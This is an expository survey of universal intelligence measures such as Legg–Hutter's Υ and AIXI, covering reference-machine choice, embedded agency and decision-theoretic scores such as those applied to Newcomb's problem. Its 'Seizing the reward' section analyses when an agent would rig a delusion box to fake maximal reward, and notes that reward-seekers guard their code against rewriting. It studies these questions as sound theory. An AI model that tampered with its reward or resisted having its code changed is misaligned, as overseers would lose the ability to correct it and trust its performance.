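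A very small machine seems safer because its design has less room for a deliberate trap. Legg and Hutter expect that small machines would roughly agree, but they don't show it. Legg and Veness are somewhat encouraged that BF, the first machine they tried, gave a sensible ranking. They also point out that a machine resembling the programming language Lisp would favor environments with compact descriptions in terms of lists, while one resembling Prolog would favor environments with logical rules. Neither language is contrived, so preferring natural machines probably wouldn't settle a close ranking.

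### Training before the test

Legg and Veness say that AIXI would score highly on any reference machine if agents could first train on sample environments. Similarly, Rathmanner and Hutter note that in sequence prediction the choice of machine matters only for short sequences, so putting prior knowledge in front of the sequence largely removes the effect of that choice.

Training an agent is harder, because what the agent sees depends on what it does. Samples would help an ordinary AIXI facing the rigged measure, since it could discover that its usual first action earns nothing. They would help an AIXI with the trap in its prior much less, because it would follow the favored policy during training too and see no evidence against the trap. A trainer could force it to try other actions, but someone could design a trap that punishes departures from that policy only after training ends.

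Leike and Hutter consider a different remedy, making the agent explore more than its prior recommends. BayesExp, an agent from Tor Lattimore's 2013 thesis, does this. Averaged over time, its expected future reward approaches the best still available in any computable environment, whichever machine supplies the prior. However, BayesExp has to take actions that, by its own estimate, are likely to be extremely dangerous or lose a great deal of reward. An agent can also meet the same long-run standard by getting stuck where very little reward is available, because even the best actions from there would earn little. The guarantee is about one agent's long-run performance and doesn't provide a way to rank two others.

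### A machine that resembles the real world

If the reference machine is complex, Legg and Veness would like it to resemble the real world. It might include three-dimensional space and elementary physics, and ideally each challenge would count in proportion to how likely it is in reality. They chose a simple machine for their first tests because complex ones are far harder to develop.

More modestly, Hibbard recommends writing environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical variables and setting upper and lower limits on their length. Short numerical programs often respond to similar actions in similar ways, as physical objects do. This lets agents learn from situations that are alike but not identical.

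This seems to be the best of the three replies for anyone who wants to know how useful an agent will be, because it gives a reason for preferring some machines to others. But whoever builds the machine has to decide what the world is like and which challenges it contains. Legg and Hutter based their measure on computation to avoid tying it to a particular culture or species, and a realistic machine partly gives up that aim. Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, suggest that dependence on the machine could even be an advantage, since there are many kinds of intelligence. For example, a machine on which chess environments are the easiest to program would give a measure of chess intelligence.

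### Symmetry between reward and punishment

Alexander and Hutter also propose a property that a reference machine should have. They allow rewards between −1 and 1, so that environments can punish as well as reward, and they keep only environments in which every agent's expected total reward also lies in that range. Each environment has a mirror image, in which every reward changes sign. Each agent has a dual, which acts as the original would if the sign of every reward it received were flipped. If an agent earns 0.3 in some environment, its dual earns −0.3 in the mirror image.

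A machine is symmetric if every environment has the same complexity as its mirror image. Alexander and Hutter prove that on such a machine, an agent's dual has the negative of the agent's score. An agent that ignores rewards is its own dual, so its score equals its negative and must be 0. Zero is a natural score for such an agent because whatever it earns by luck in one environment, it loses in the mirror image.

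On a symmetric machine, the steady policy scores 0 in the coin game because it ignores rewards. The copying policy also scores 0, because it learns from the coins but never checks whether a correct guess brings a reward or a punishment. The two policies therefore tie whatever the weights are, whereas on the original measure the weights decided which one scored higher.

Even among symmetric machines, the ranking of agents that do respond to rewards depends on the choice of machine. Alexander and Hutter show how to convert any universal machine, including a badly chosen one, into a symmetric one by adding to each program a first bit that determines whether to reverse the rewards. Legg and Veness had used the same method earlier. If the specialist and the generalist both earn exactly 0 in the mirror images of A, B and C, the extra bit halves their scores on both of the machines compared above,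 and their order still flips between the two machines.

### When a better agent also scores 0

Alexander and Pedersen's *Explicit Legg-Hutter intelligence calculations which suggest non-Archimedean intelligence* constructs a stranger tie. Its "Garden of Eden" environment first gives a reward of 1. The agent receives −1 the first time it takes a forbidden action, and all other rewards are 0. The total is therefore 1 for an agent that never takes the forbidden action and 0 for any other.

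Alexander and Pedersen compare an agent that takes the forbidden action 1% of the time with one that takes it 99% of the time. They use a machine that is symmetric except that the Garden has a complexity of 1 bit and its mirror image 2 bits. Both agents ignore rewards, so each agent's results in every other environment are cancelled by its results in that environment's mirror image. Each agent's score is therefore (1/2 − 1/4) times its expected total in the Garden.

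After 100 opportunities to take the forbidden action, the first agent has a 37% chance of having avoided it, while the second has a chance of 10⁻²⁰⁰. But the measure takes the limit as the number of rounds goes to infinity, and both chances shrink to 0. Both agents therefore score 0, even though the first is better over any finite period and the Garden is the only environment that counts.

Alexander and Pedersen solve this by keeping the score after every round instead of only the limit. The hyperreal numbers, which extend the ordinary numbers with infinitely small ones, can represent this sequence of scores as a single number. The 1% agent then gets the higher score, though both scores are infinitely close to 0. Number systems with infinitely small quantities are called non-Archimedean, hence the paper's title. The method also requires the environments' expected totals to stay between −1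 and 1 after every round as well as in the limit.

The machine in this example is contrived. Alexander and Pedersen conjecture that similar ties occur on more familiar machines, but they cannot give an example because the full sum is too hard to work with. A fixed discount rate would also separate the two agents, but it would impose the limited horizon that Legg and Hutter wanted to avoid. The problem seems less serious than the trap, because here the measure misses a difference between two agents, whereas a badly chosen machine can put the worse agent first.

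### Should simple environments count more at all?

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski object to the simplicity weighting itself. They find "simplicity" too vague to guide decisions and expect that people, and perhaps superintelligent machines, would interpret it in different ways. They also know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely to be real. The machine learning argument they discuss defends preferring simple hypotheses as a way to learn well, without assuming that the truth is simple.

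Kolmogorov complexity makes simplicity precise only after someone chooses a reference machine. Legg and Hutter could defend giving simpler environments more weight by saying that they want to reward agents for using Occam's razor, whether or not simple environments are more common. The need to keep the total score finite is a weaker defense, because the weights could shrink along any list of environments, whether or not the simple ones come first.

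Dominitz and Manski point out that decision theory has criteria that need no weights. Maximin ranks policies by their worst result. Minimax regret ranks them by their largest shortfall, in any environment, from the best result possible there. Adding a third policy to the coin game, one that always guesses 2, shows how both criteria work.

| Policy | Fair coins | 90% coins | Worst result | Largest regret |
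|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.500 | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0.630 |
| Copying | 0.438 | 0.434 | 0.434 | 0.376 |
| Always guess 2 | 0.250 | 0.810 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Maximin favors the copying policy and minimax regret favors always guessing 2, so one still has to choose a criterion. Neither criterion can rank agents across all computable environments. Maximin gives every policy a score of 0, because some environments never give any reward. With two actions, any policy, even a random one, has some sequence of 30 actions that it produces with a probability of at most one in a billion. In an environment that gives full reward for that sequence and none for any other, the policy's regret is almost 1. Longer sequences bring the regret arbitrarily close to 1, so all policies tie under minimax regret too.

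These criteria are therefore useful only with a narrower set of environments. Dominitz and Manski regard intelligence as largely the ability to specify a realistic set, one that omits the environments credible information rules out without assuming more than is known. They concede that "realistic" and "credible" are also hard to define.

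## Ranking programs that run inside the world

Υ ranks programs only by the policies they compute. The program that factors a large number before each guess in the coin game gets the same score as the one that guesses at once, because Legg and Hutter's environments wait as long as the agent needs for each action. Orseau and Ring (2012) note in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* that a real agent designed to match AIXI, the agent with the highest Υ, would compute forever and never take an action.

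### A machine that acts on every cycle

One repair is to run each program on a fixed machine that acts at regular intervals, whether or not the program has finished. Stuart Russell proposed a standard of this kind, called bounded optimality, in 1995. As Orseau and Ring describe it, the program runs for one time step, such as 0.01 seconds, and resumes its calculation in the next. If it has not produced an action by the end of a step, the machine takes a default action. Orseau and Ring combine this idea with the Legg–Hutter measure by limiting the computing steps in each round and the memory that holds the program and its data.

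Vanessa Kosoy described a similar set-up in *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories* (2013), a year before the first updateless measure. In every cycle, a machine M reads an action from one of its registers and writes the next observation into another. When M runs a program Q, it follows some policy π_Q, and the score of Q is Υ(π_Q). Q*(n) is the highest-scoring program of at most n bits.

This change can reverse a ranking. Suppose the coin game has a weight of 0.8 on fair coins and 0.2 on 90% coins, and the default action is to guess 0 heads. That guess is right in only about 20% of rounds.

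| Program | Score if the environment waits | Score on the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Steady policy, immediate answer | 0.436 | 0.436 |
| Steady policy, after three cycles of factoring | 0.436 | 0.231 |
| Miniature AIXI, after one cycle of preparation | about 0.47 | about 0.35 |

The miniature AIXI has the best policy of the three, but its program isn't ready in the first round, when half of the total reward is at stake.

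The limit on length matters too. In ten rounds of the coin game, a table with a guess for every possible record of past tosses has 29,524 entries and takes up about 47,000 bits. A limit of 10,000 bits excludes this table but allows a short program that computes the same guesses, though Υ alone cannot distinguish the two.

Only finitely many programs have at most n bits, so at least one of them has the highest score. Kosoy expects that no general method can find such a program, because finding one involves Υ. However, Orseau and Ring point out that the solution to their version of the problem is itself computable, unlike AIXI.

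The repair makes the measure depend on the choice of M as well as the reference machine, because M's instruction set determines which programs are short and fast. The repair is also incomplete, because the environment receives only a program's actions and cannot respond to anything else about it. Two programs that send the same actions before each deadline therefore still tie, even if one of them heats the room or leaves its plans where a rival can read them.

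### What an outside agent cannot foresee

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare AIXI to Alexei, a person playing a video game. He sees the game through a screen and affects it through a controller. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself, because nothing in the game can change how he thinks. Emmy, in contrast, lives inside the world she acts on. She is smaller than that world and made of the same kind of parts, she can alter herself, and no fixed boundary separates her inputs and outputs from the rest of the world.

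The best-known objection to Alexei's position is Eliezer Yudkowsky's anvil problem. *Anvil Problem*, a page on the Alignment Forum, reports his argument that AIXI would at some point drop an anvil on its own head to see what happens. This is because AIXI, when it evaluates an action, assumes that it will choose the best available action in every later round. It can consider an environment in which an anvil crushes a computer, and it can predict what a nearby camera would show afterwards. But in all of these environments it expects to go on choosing actions exactly as well as before.

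This doesn't prove that AIXI would drop the anvil. AIXI considers some environments that give no more reward after such an event, and if smaller knocks to the computer have lowered its reward, it has some evidence that a large one would be worse. But it can't reason that the computer produces its actions and that a broken computer will stop producing them. Υ has the same limitation, because the policy keeps working in every environment in the sum. A program therefore gains nothing by protecting its hardware unless the rewards happen to depend on whether it does.

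Rob Bensinger's *The Problem with AIXI* argues that this separation is a worse flaw than incomputability. Bensinger lists three symptoms: AIXI behaves as if it were immortal, its preferences concern only its own experience, and it has no concept of improving itself.

An environment that contains the agent's code can base rewards on that code. Orseau and Ring note that for any agent, there is an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. Two programs with the same policy can therefore earn different rewards. The environments in Υ can also penalize a policy, but they can't distinguish between two programs that follow it.

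### Seizing the reward

A real agent could probably also interfere with its own inputs. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), model this with a "delusion box" that sits between the environment and the agent's senses. With every action, the agent sends the box a program that alters the next observation. An agent that seeks reward can program the box to report the maximum reward of 1 in every round.

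Ring and Orseau work out when the agent would do this. Let p be the probability it assigns to having such a box, and r the average reward it expects if the box exists and it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least p. Not using it is worth at most pr + (1 − p), even if the agent would get the full reward in a world without a box. The first value is larger when

p > 1/(2 − r).

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 from honest work will therefore use the box by the time it is 67% sure that the box exists. If it expects 0.9, the threshold is 91%.

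Giving the agent a goal instead of a reward signal doesn't help if the goal still concerns observations. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent has the box display whatever counts as success, and an agent that tries to predict its inputs has the box show something predictable. Of the four agents they study, only the knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box, because the box provides no information about the world outside.

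Υ counts seized rewards like any others, since Legg and Hutter treat the goal system as part of the environment. Finding a way to tamper with that system may well take intelligence, but a high score then gives the designer little assurance that the agent would do the job the reward was meant to encourage. Kosoy traces the problem to scoring actions and observations instead of the universe itself, and later measures use utility functions defined over universes. Some more general utility functions make a trivial program optimal, so Kosoy suggests looking for a score that doesn't require choosing a utility function in advance.

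Ring and Orseau also consider environments that can rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the only possible replacement is a program that always receives a reward of 0. The best reward-seeking agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its original code. Since a reward-seeker that can foresee losing its code has a strong reason to guard it, AIXI's carelessness about anvils does not come from its interest in reward.

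### Could evolution have used this measure?

Kosoy's verifiability problem starts from the fact that natural selection produced intelligent humans. Nature has only limited computing resources, as far as anyone knows, so Kosoy infers that it must be possible to measure intelligence with limited resources. Υ fails this requirement. An environment's weight depends on its program's length, not its running time, and some very short programs run for an extremely long time before they halt. As n increases, the longest running time among halting n-bit programs grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. Simulating a random sample of environments would therefore take an impractical amount of computation on average. Legg and Veness could run their test only because they discarded slow programs.

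Kosoy mentions one possible remedy, replacing the Solomonoff measure with a similar distribution that allows efficient prediction, but doubts that this would be conceptually right. Another possibility is that intelligence takes little computation to measure, but no short program with modest resources can find an agent with a human-level score. Evolution would then have succeeded by luck, and we would know only about the lucky case because the others produced no observers. Engineers could build such an agent only by using the human brain as a template.

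The inference from evolution seems too strong. Selection depends on how many offspring organisms leave in the surroundings they meet. It can favor intelligence if intelligence helps them reproduce, without anything calculating an average over all computable environments. The problem counts against Υ as a description of what evolution selected for, but it counts less against Υ as an ideal, because Legg and Hutter never required that anyone be able to compute it.

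### Programs that their environment computes

Orseau and Ring's measure removes the separation between agent and environment in two stages. In the first, the agent's code and memory are part of the environment, but an outside device with unlimited computing power still runs the code. In each round, the agent proposes its next version, and the environment determines what that version will be. In the second stage, the outside device is gone, and the agent is a string of bits that the environment itself computes, as physics does with a real computer.

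The score of an initial program p is the utility that a world tends to contain after somebody puts p into it. Written out in full, Orseau and Ring's formula amounts to

V(p) = E[ Σ γ_t · u(x_1, …, x_t) | x_1 = p ].

Here x_t is the state at time t of the part of the world that the utility function u depends on, which may be the agent's memory or the whole environment. The sum runs over all steps after the start. The weights γ_t add up to at most 1, and u lies between 0 and 1, so the score does too. E is the average under the distribution ρ, which gives the probability of each next state. The definition needs no time limit, because the environment determines how much computing the agent gets. Orseau and Ring limit the length of p, since the best program might otherwise be infinitely long. The limit represents the number of bits that programmers are prepared to write, and the agent may grow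 beyond it later.

One example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules. The agent starts as a square of cells. Its utility is 1 while a certain pattern, its "heart", survives, and 0 afterwards. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can destroy the heart, so a good program may have to notice and avoid them.

As an invented example, suppose the steps have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the two programs being scored are a bare heart and a heart behind a shield. Gliders from the left destroy the bare heart at step 3, but the shield protects the other heart from them. Gliders from above miss the bare heart but bounce off the shield and destroy the heart behind it at step 2.

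| Program | Gliders from the left | Gliders from above | Score if left has probability 0.5 | Score if left has probability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare heart | 0.75 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.80 |
| Shielded heart | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

This measure ranks programs directly. A program's speed, its heat and the visibility of its code can all affect what the world does next, and so its score. An anvil falling on the program's hardware is treated like any other event that lowers utility. The measure also avoids a self-reference puzzle, because the program doesn't have to calculate the consequences of its own calculations. Whoever applies the formula calculates each program's value from outside the world and picks the program with the highest value.

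However, the order depends entirely on ρ. The shielded heart leads only if gliders come from the left with a probability above 2/3, and the formula doesn't specify that probability. Kosoy objects that the framework is too general without some constraint on ρ. Orseau and Ring suggest thinking of ρ as a universal distribution biased by everything people know about the world, but they don't construct one, and they concede that they have very little insight into it. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, similarly write that the model seems to capture all the problems of embedded agents but assumes so little that they are not convinced it is a useful theory of intelligence. Kosoy's own measures start from the Solomonoff measure and add assumptions about the agent's hardware.

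### Agents that predict their own actions

Wyeth and Hutter stay closer to AIXI. Ordinary AIXI models how the environment responds to each action, but not where the actions come from. Their variant, joint AIXI, applies the Solomonoff measure to the whole sequence of actions, observations and rewards, as if a single program had produced all of it. It then plans as usual, using its predictions for each possible action. Researchers had usually assumed that this obvious modification would fail, but Wyeth and Hutter found no detailed analysis of it.

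Joint AIXI can provably fail to learn a very simple environment, one that repeats each action back to the agent. For some infinite sequences of actions, the probability that its model assigns to the correct responses so far shrinks towards 0. In ordinary AIXI's mixture, that probability is always at least the weight of the repeating environment, which is a fixed positive number.

Predicting actions can interfere with predicting the environment. For example, one hypothesis might treat actions as coin tosses and predict with certainty that the environment repeats them, while another predicts every action correctly but gives each repetition a probability of only 0.9. After ten rounds in which the environment repeats every action, the first hypothesis has given the whole sequence a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, and the second 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The second gains weight because it predicts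 the actions better, although it predicts the environment worse. If a program could generate the actions, some other hypothesis would get both right and eventually outweigh these two, but no program can generate the sequences in the proof.

Wyeth and Hutter also have a positive result for the Solomonoff measure, which leaves some probability unassigned because some programs stop printing. If the predictions are rescaled at every step to add up to 1, the model learns to predict any deterministic computable environment, whatever actions the agent takes. Whether anything similar holds for environments that involve chance is an open problem.

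The negative result is weaker than it may sound, because it assumes that an adversary picks the actions. Joint AIXI picks its own actions and may never produce a harmful sequence, so nobody yet knows whether it would behave well in reasonable environments. Useful guarantees are hard to find because its actions are not computable either, and its hypotheses therefore don't include the process that generates its history.

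Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, also predicts its own behavior, but it keeps its beliefs about its policy separate from its beliefs about the environment. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proves that Self-AIXI eventually performs within a small margin of the best possible, without the strong assumptions that Catt and colleagues needed. The paper proves the same for a new agent that predicts its future reward directly instead of modeling the environment, provided that its hypotheses include the truth about that reward.

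### Universes that contain the agent

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, including Hutter, 2025) proposes a way for an agent's hypotheses to include the agent itself. Each hypothesis is a "universe", a single rule that produces both the agent's actions and everything it observes. The agent updates the weights of these universes after each observation and each of its own actions, so its actions can be evidence about the world.

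They illustrate the difference with two identical agents that must each cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 0.7 if both cooperate and 0.3 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator gets 0. An embedded agent might give a weight of 0.45 to universes where both cooperate, 0.45 to those where both defect, and 0.05 to each mismatch. If it cooperates, universes where its twin also cooperates have 90% of the remaining weight, so it expects 0.63. It expects only 0.37 if it defects, so it cooperates. An agent that treats its twin's choice as independent of its own, with even odds, expects 0.35 from cooperating and 0.65 from defecting, so it defects.

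A preference for simplicity tends to produce links like the one created by the weights in this example. If two agents each take 1,000 bits to describe, a universe in which both run the same code may take little more than 1,000 bits, while one with two unrelated agents takes about 2,000. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the Solomonoff measure always links policies and environments to some extent, whatever the reference machine, and that the link can be arbitrarily strong.

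The agent's predictions can become accurate only if its hypotheses include the universe it is in. Economists call this having a grain of truth. This is hard because adding the agent to the hypotheses changes its predictions, and therefore its behavior, so the hypotheses may no longer include the changed agent. Meulemans and colleagues solve this with an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can. A program can query the oracle about whether the probability of a certain next bit is greater than some number, where the probability comes from a weighted mixture of all programs that can consult the same oracle, within certain limits. The definition is circular, but they prove that an oracle with consistent answers exists. The oracle may answer at random when the probability exactly equals the number in the question.

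The construction has drawbacks. Programs can query the oracle only a limited number of times before each bit of output, so the agents can't plan over an infinite future, and they must all share the same prior. An older kind of oracle avoids both restrictions, but it assigns probability arbitrarily when a program never halts. Each agent must also give every possible action nonzero probability. Otherwise, calculating the consequences of an action it knows it won't take would mean dividing by zero, as Demski and Garrabrant explain for embedded agents in general.

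Whether these agents would avoid the anvil seems to depend on how they plan. One version plans over the whole future and replaces its predictions of its own later actions with the best possible ones, so like AIXI it assumes that it will keep choosing well. Another version plans a limited number of steps ahead and then relies on its predictions of what it will actually do. That agent could in principle predict that a blow to its computer would ruin its later actions, and take that loss into account. Neither version is penalized for the computation it uses, and both still receive reward as a signal that they might seize control of.

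## Scoring a program as a decision: evidential and causal versions

Orseau and Ring score a program by what tends to happen after somebody puts it into the world. Kosoy's *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories* treats installing the program as a decision and scores the program by the value of that decision. For example, an AI programmer decides what code to enter into a robot, and natural selection makes a "decision" about human DNA. Kosoy's February 2014 post, *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT*, phrases the question as "what should I program into my robot?"

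Philosophers disagree about how to value decisions, so each decision theory gives its own measure of intelligence. The theories differ when a decision is evidence about something it doesn't cause. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger, 2023) explains that evidential decision theory values an act by the outcomes one should expect given that one does it. Causal decision theory counts only what the act can bring about.

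### A prior that includes the hardware

Both versions need a probability distribution over universes. Kosoy describes a universe as a sequence of states, each coded as a whole number. A state might be a computer's memory and the signals the computer exchanges with its surroundings, or all the cells in a grid like the Game of Life. The Solomonoff measure applies to such sequences, but it is too general by itself, because choosing a program sensibly requires some idea of how the machine that runs it works.

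Kosoy therefore adds an innate model, N, which contains the programmer's assumptions about the hardware and perhaps about the rest of the world. The 2013 quasi-Solomonoff measure is the Solomonoff measure updated on t steps in which the universe obeyed N. The program is whatever a certain part of the state, such as a block of memory, contains at step t. A larger t represents more evidence for N.

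Suppose there are only three hypotheses. The first has weight 1/2 but breaks the hardware's rules at once. The second has weight 1/8 and always obeys them. The third has weight 1/16 and obeys them for 100 steps, after which an anvil crushes the computer. If t is 50, the first hypothesis drops out and the other two have probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. If t is 200, only the second remains. Unlike Υ, this measure can therefore give weight to universes in which the computer stops working, and a program can gain by preventing that.

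The details of the update depend on how much N specifies:

- A constraint model only separates allowed changes of state from forbidden ones. Kosoy conditions the Solomonoff measure on every change up to step t being allowed.
- A complete model gives the odds of each next state. The universe follows those odds until step t, and the Solomonoff measure takes over afterwards.
- A dynamics model gives the laws but not the starting conditions. Kosoy draws one universe from the Solomonoff measure, lets a second one develop from the same start under the model's laws, and keeps only the cases in which the two agree up to step t.

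Kosoy recommends a detailed innate model and a very simple reference machine, and expects the choice of machine to matter less as the model becomes more detailed. That seems right for anything the model covers. But a detailed model wouldn't remove a trap like Leike and Hutter's, because the update doesn't favor an ordinary universe over one that obeys the hardware's rules until step t and punishes some behavior afterwards.

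### Pink unicorns

The evidential score of a program Q is

I_E(Q) = E[ U | the machine contains Q at step t ].

U is a utility function that scores the whole universe, and E is the average under the quasi-Solomonoff measure. The score is the average utility over only those universes in which the machine happens to contain Q.

In Kosoy's counterexample, pink unicorns are fond of one particular program and tend to install it wherever they exist. The unicorns also make the universe very valuable according to U. The program's presence is good evidence of unicorns, so its evidential score is high even though the program itself achieves little.

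Suppose unicorn universes have a probability of 0.1 and a utility of 1 whatever the program does. In all other universes, a capable program produces a utility of 0.6 and an idle one 0.2. Those universes contain the capable program 99% of the time and the idle one 1% of the time, and in unicorn universes these percentages are swapped. The probability of unicorns given the idle program is then about 92%, so the idle program's evidential score is 0.92 × 1 + 0.08 × 0.2, or about 0.93. The capable program scores about 0.60.

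Kosoy considers the extra probability of unicorns unjustified, because a programmer who installs the idle program knows that no unicorn put it there. But the innate model doesn't include the programmer, so under the measure the program's presence must have some other explanation.

### The causal score

The causal score avoids this with what Kosoy calls a "divine intervention". At step t, a miracle overwrites the relevant part of the machine's memory with Q, whatever happened before. The score is the average utility over all universes after this change. Since the miracle is equally likely in every universe, the program's presence is no longer evidence of unicorns.

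| Program | Utility without unicorns | Utility with unicorns | Evidential score | Causal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Idle | 0.2 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.28 |

The causal score ranks the capable program first, but it ignores evidence that a sensible program would use. A robot that finds a routine for walking in low gravity in its own code might infer that its builders meant to send it to the Moon. A program chosen for its causal score would gain nothing from that inference, because the score is calculated as if the program's code came from a miracle. Kosoy later called this a severe mental disability.

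The more famous difficulty is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. The player can take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A very good predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected the player to one-box, and left the box empty otherwise.

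Huttegger works through a case in which the box contains the million with a probability of 90% if the player one-boxes and 10% if the player two-boxes. Under evidential decision theory, one-boxing is worth $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000. Causal decision theory uses the same probability for both choices, because the choice can't change what is already in the box. If that probability is 50%, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever the probability is.

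Evidential decision theory favors one-boxing even when the predictor is much less accurate than this. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, calculate that an accuracy slightly above 50.05% is enough. They argue that similar situations are fairly common, for instance when employers judge whether an employee is trustworthy, and that prediction is even easier for someone with an AI's source code. They also cite a 2009 survey in which 31.4% of philosophers favored two-boxing and 21.3% favored one-boxing.

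In Kosoy's version, another agent predicts what the program will do and fills the boxes before step t. The miracle comes too late to affect the boxes, so replacing a one-boxing program with a two-boxing one always adds $1,000. The causal score therefore ranks the two-boxing program higher, even though machines that contain two-boxing programs without a miracle mostly face an empty box. If the predictor instead waits until after step t and reads the installed program, the miracle changes the prediction, and the one-boxing program has the higher causal score.

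### Predictors that the original measure leaves out

Newcomb's problem doesn't arise for Υ, because a Legg–Hutter environment responds only to the history and the latest action. Two policies that have acted alike so far face the same probabilities for the next observation and reward, even if they will act differently afterward.

Such an environment can imitate the payoffs by waiting for the choice and then paying $1 million with 90% probability to an agent that took one box. But then the choice causes the payment, so the two decision theories agree. The environment can't fill the box according to the agent's policy and then let the agent look inside before choosing.

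*Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (Hoang, 2020) shows how much this restriction protects AIXI. If a predictor knows how likely an agent thinks it is to choose each of ten boxes, it can put a prize in a box that the agent thinks it has at most a 1/10 chance of choosing. Even if the agent is told where the prize is, it must then believe that it has at least a 90% chance of choosing an empty box. No decision method can avoid this when the predictor has access to the agent's beliefs about its own choice, but AIXI's environments have no such access.

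*Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) lifts the restriction. Its extended environments take the agent's policy as an input and can compute what the agent would do after any history, including histories that never occur. Rewinding an ordinary environment would not have the same effect, because the agent would remember its first attempt. The new measure, Υ_ext, otherwise has the same form as Υ, with total rewards between −1 and 1.

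In one example from Alexander and colleagues, a button appears in 25% of rounds. The agent gains 1 if it pushes the button and loses 1 if it doesn't. When there is no button, the environment simulates the agent to find out whether it would have pushed one. If so, the agent loses 1, and otherwise it gains 1. An agent that always pushes averages 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 per round, while one that never pushes averages 0.5. Yet each push earns a reward and does not reduce later rewards, much like taking the second box in Newcomb's problem. Alexander and colleagues ran four standard learning agents for 100,000 steps, and all of them averaged a loss of between 0.24 and 0.50 per step.

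Υ_ext can distinguish between policies that always get the same score under Υ. Suppose one agent always turns left, and another does the same except that it would turn right if it had ever turned right before. Neither agent ever reaches a history that includes a right turn, so they get the same rewards in every ordinary environment. An extended environment can give the first agent a reward of 1 and the second 0. However, the definition requires each environment to respond identically to all programs that implement the same policy. A fast program and a slow one for the same policy therefore still get the same score, so Υ_ext doesn't serve the purpose for which Kosoy wanted a new measure.

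Alexander and colleagues point out that one-boxing is clearly the best policy once Newcomb's problem is written as an extended environment. This doesn't refute defenders of two-boxing, who are talking about a player who has to choose after the prediction. Υ_ext compares whole policies, and the predictor consults whichever policy is being tested, so picking the best policy is like choosing before the prediction.

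An agent that learns by trial and error may never arrive at the best policy. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites a result by Bell and colleagues that, in a narrower class of such environments, agents that learn the value of each action can't settle on an unratifiable policy. A policy is unratifiable if an agent would want to abandon it once it was sure of following it. One-boxing is unratifiable because an agent that is sure to one-box can expect a full box, and taking both boxes would then pay $1,000 more.

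### The metatickle score

Kosoy's 2013 post proposed an updateless remedy, which the 2014 post calls unsatisfactory. In April 2013 Kosoy also tried to repair the evidential score by borrowing from philosophers who wanted evidential decision theory to recommend two-boxing.

Huttegger explains their argument with a tickle. Suppose a player feels a tickle in one finger exactly when the million is in the box. Once the player has noticed whether the tickle is there, the choice of boxes provides no further evidence about the million, so evidential decision theory recommends taking both. Ellery Eells argued that a rational player always has such a signal in the knowledge of the player's own beliefs and desires, because whatever the predictor detected must have influenced the choice through those beliefs and desires. Philosophers call this knowledge a "metatickle".

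For Kosoy, the corresponding knowledge is that some process selected the program for its intelligence. Anyone who knows this has little reason to explain the program by unicorns. Putting a detailed programmer into the innate model would be impractical, so Kosoy assumes a generic optimization process whose power is a number β. The definition works as follows:

1. Start with the quasi-Solomonoff measure.
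2. For each hypothesis about the universe's physics, work out the average intelligence of the programs that the machine would contain at step t.
3. Give more weight to hypotheses with a higher average. The larger β is, the stronger this effect.
4. Define the intelligence of Q as the expected utility under the new weights, given that the machine contains Q.

Step 2 uses the quantity that step 4 defines, so the measure is the solution to an equation. Kosoy had not proved that a solution exists or is unique, but expected the unicorn effect to disappear as β became very large.

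The invented unicorn example has more than one solution. Suppose step 3 multiplies each weight by e^(β × average intelligence), with β = 50. In one solution, the capable program scores 0.60 and the idle one 0.20, because almost all the weight moves to universes without unicorns, as Kosoy hoped. In another, the idle program scores 1.00 and the capable one 0.85. If the idle program counts as intelligent, the unicorns look like a successful optimization process. Most of the weight then moves to their universes, where the high utility gives the idle program the high score that was assumed. Raising β doesn't remove this solution, so the definition would need a rule for choosing between them.

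Brian Skyrms found a similar difficulty in the philosophers' argument. In the model that Huttegger describes, a player keeps revising the probability of taking both boxes, depending on which option currently looks better. As the player becomes more certain, the choice provides less evidence about what is in the box. A player who begins undecided leans towards one box, and the evidence weakens until one-boxing raises the probability of the million by only 0.001. The two options then look equally good, so deliberation stops and the player never reaches the two-boxing that Eells predicted. The two theories agree in other models of deliberation that Huttegger offers, but not for players who doubt that they will fully carry out their decisions.

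The metatickle score's recommendation in Newcomb's problem depends on when the predictor fills the boxes. If it fills them after step t, it can read the program, and one-boxing programs score higher. If it fills them earlier, it can only model the process that will select the program, and two-boxing programs score higher. If one-boxing programs scored higher in this second case, the process would probably select one, so the predictor would put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. A two-boxing program selected by chance would then get $1,001,000 and a one-boxing program only $1,000,000, which contradicts the assumption. The assumption that two-boxing programs score higher is consistent, because the predictor then leaves the opaque box empty, and two-boxing programs get $1,000 while one-boxing programs get nothing.

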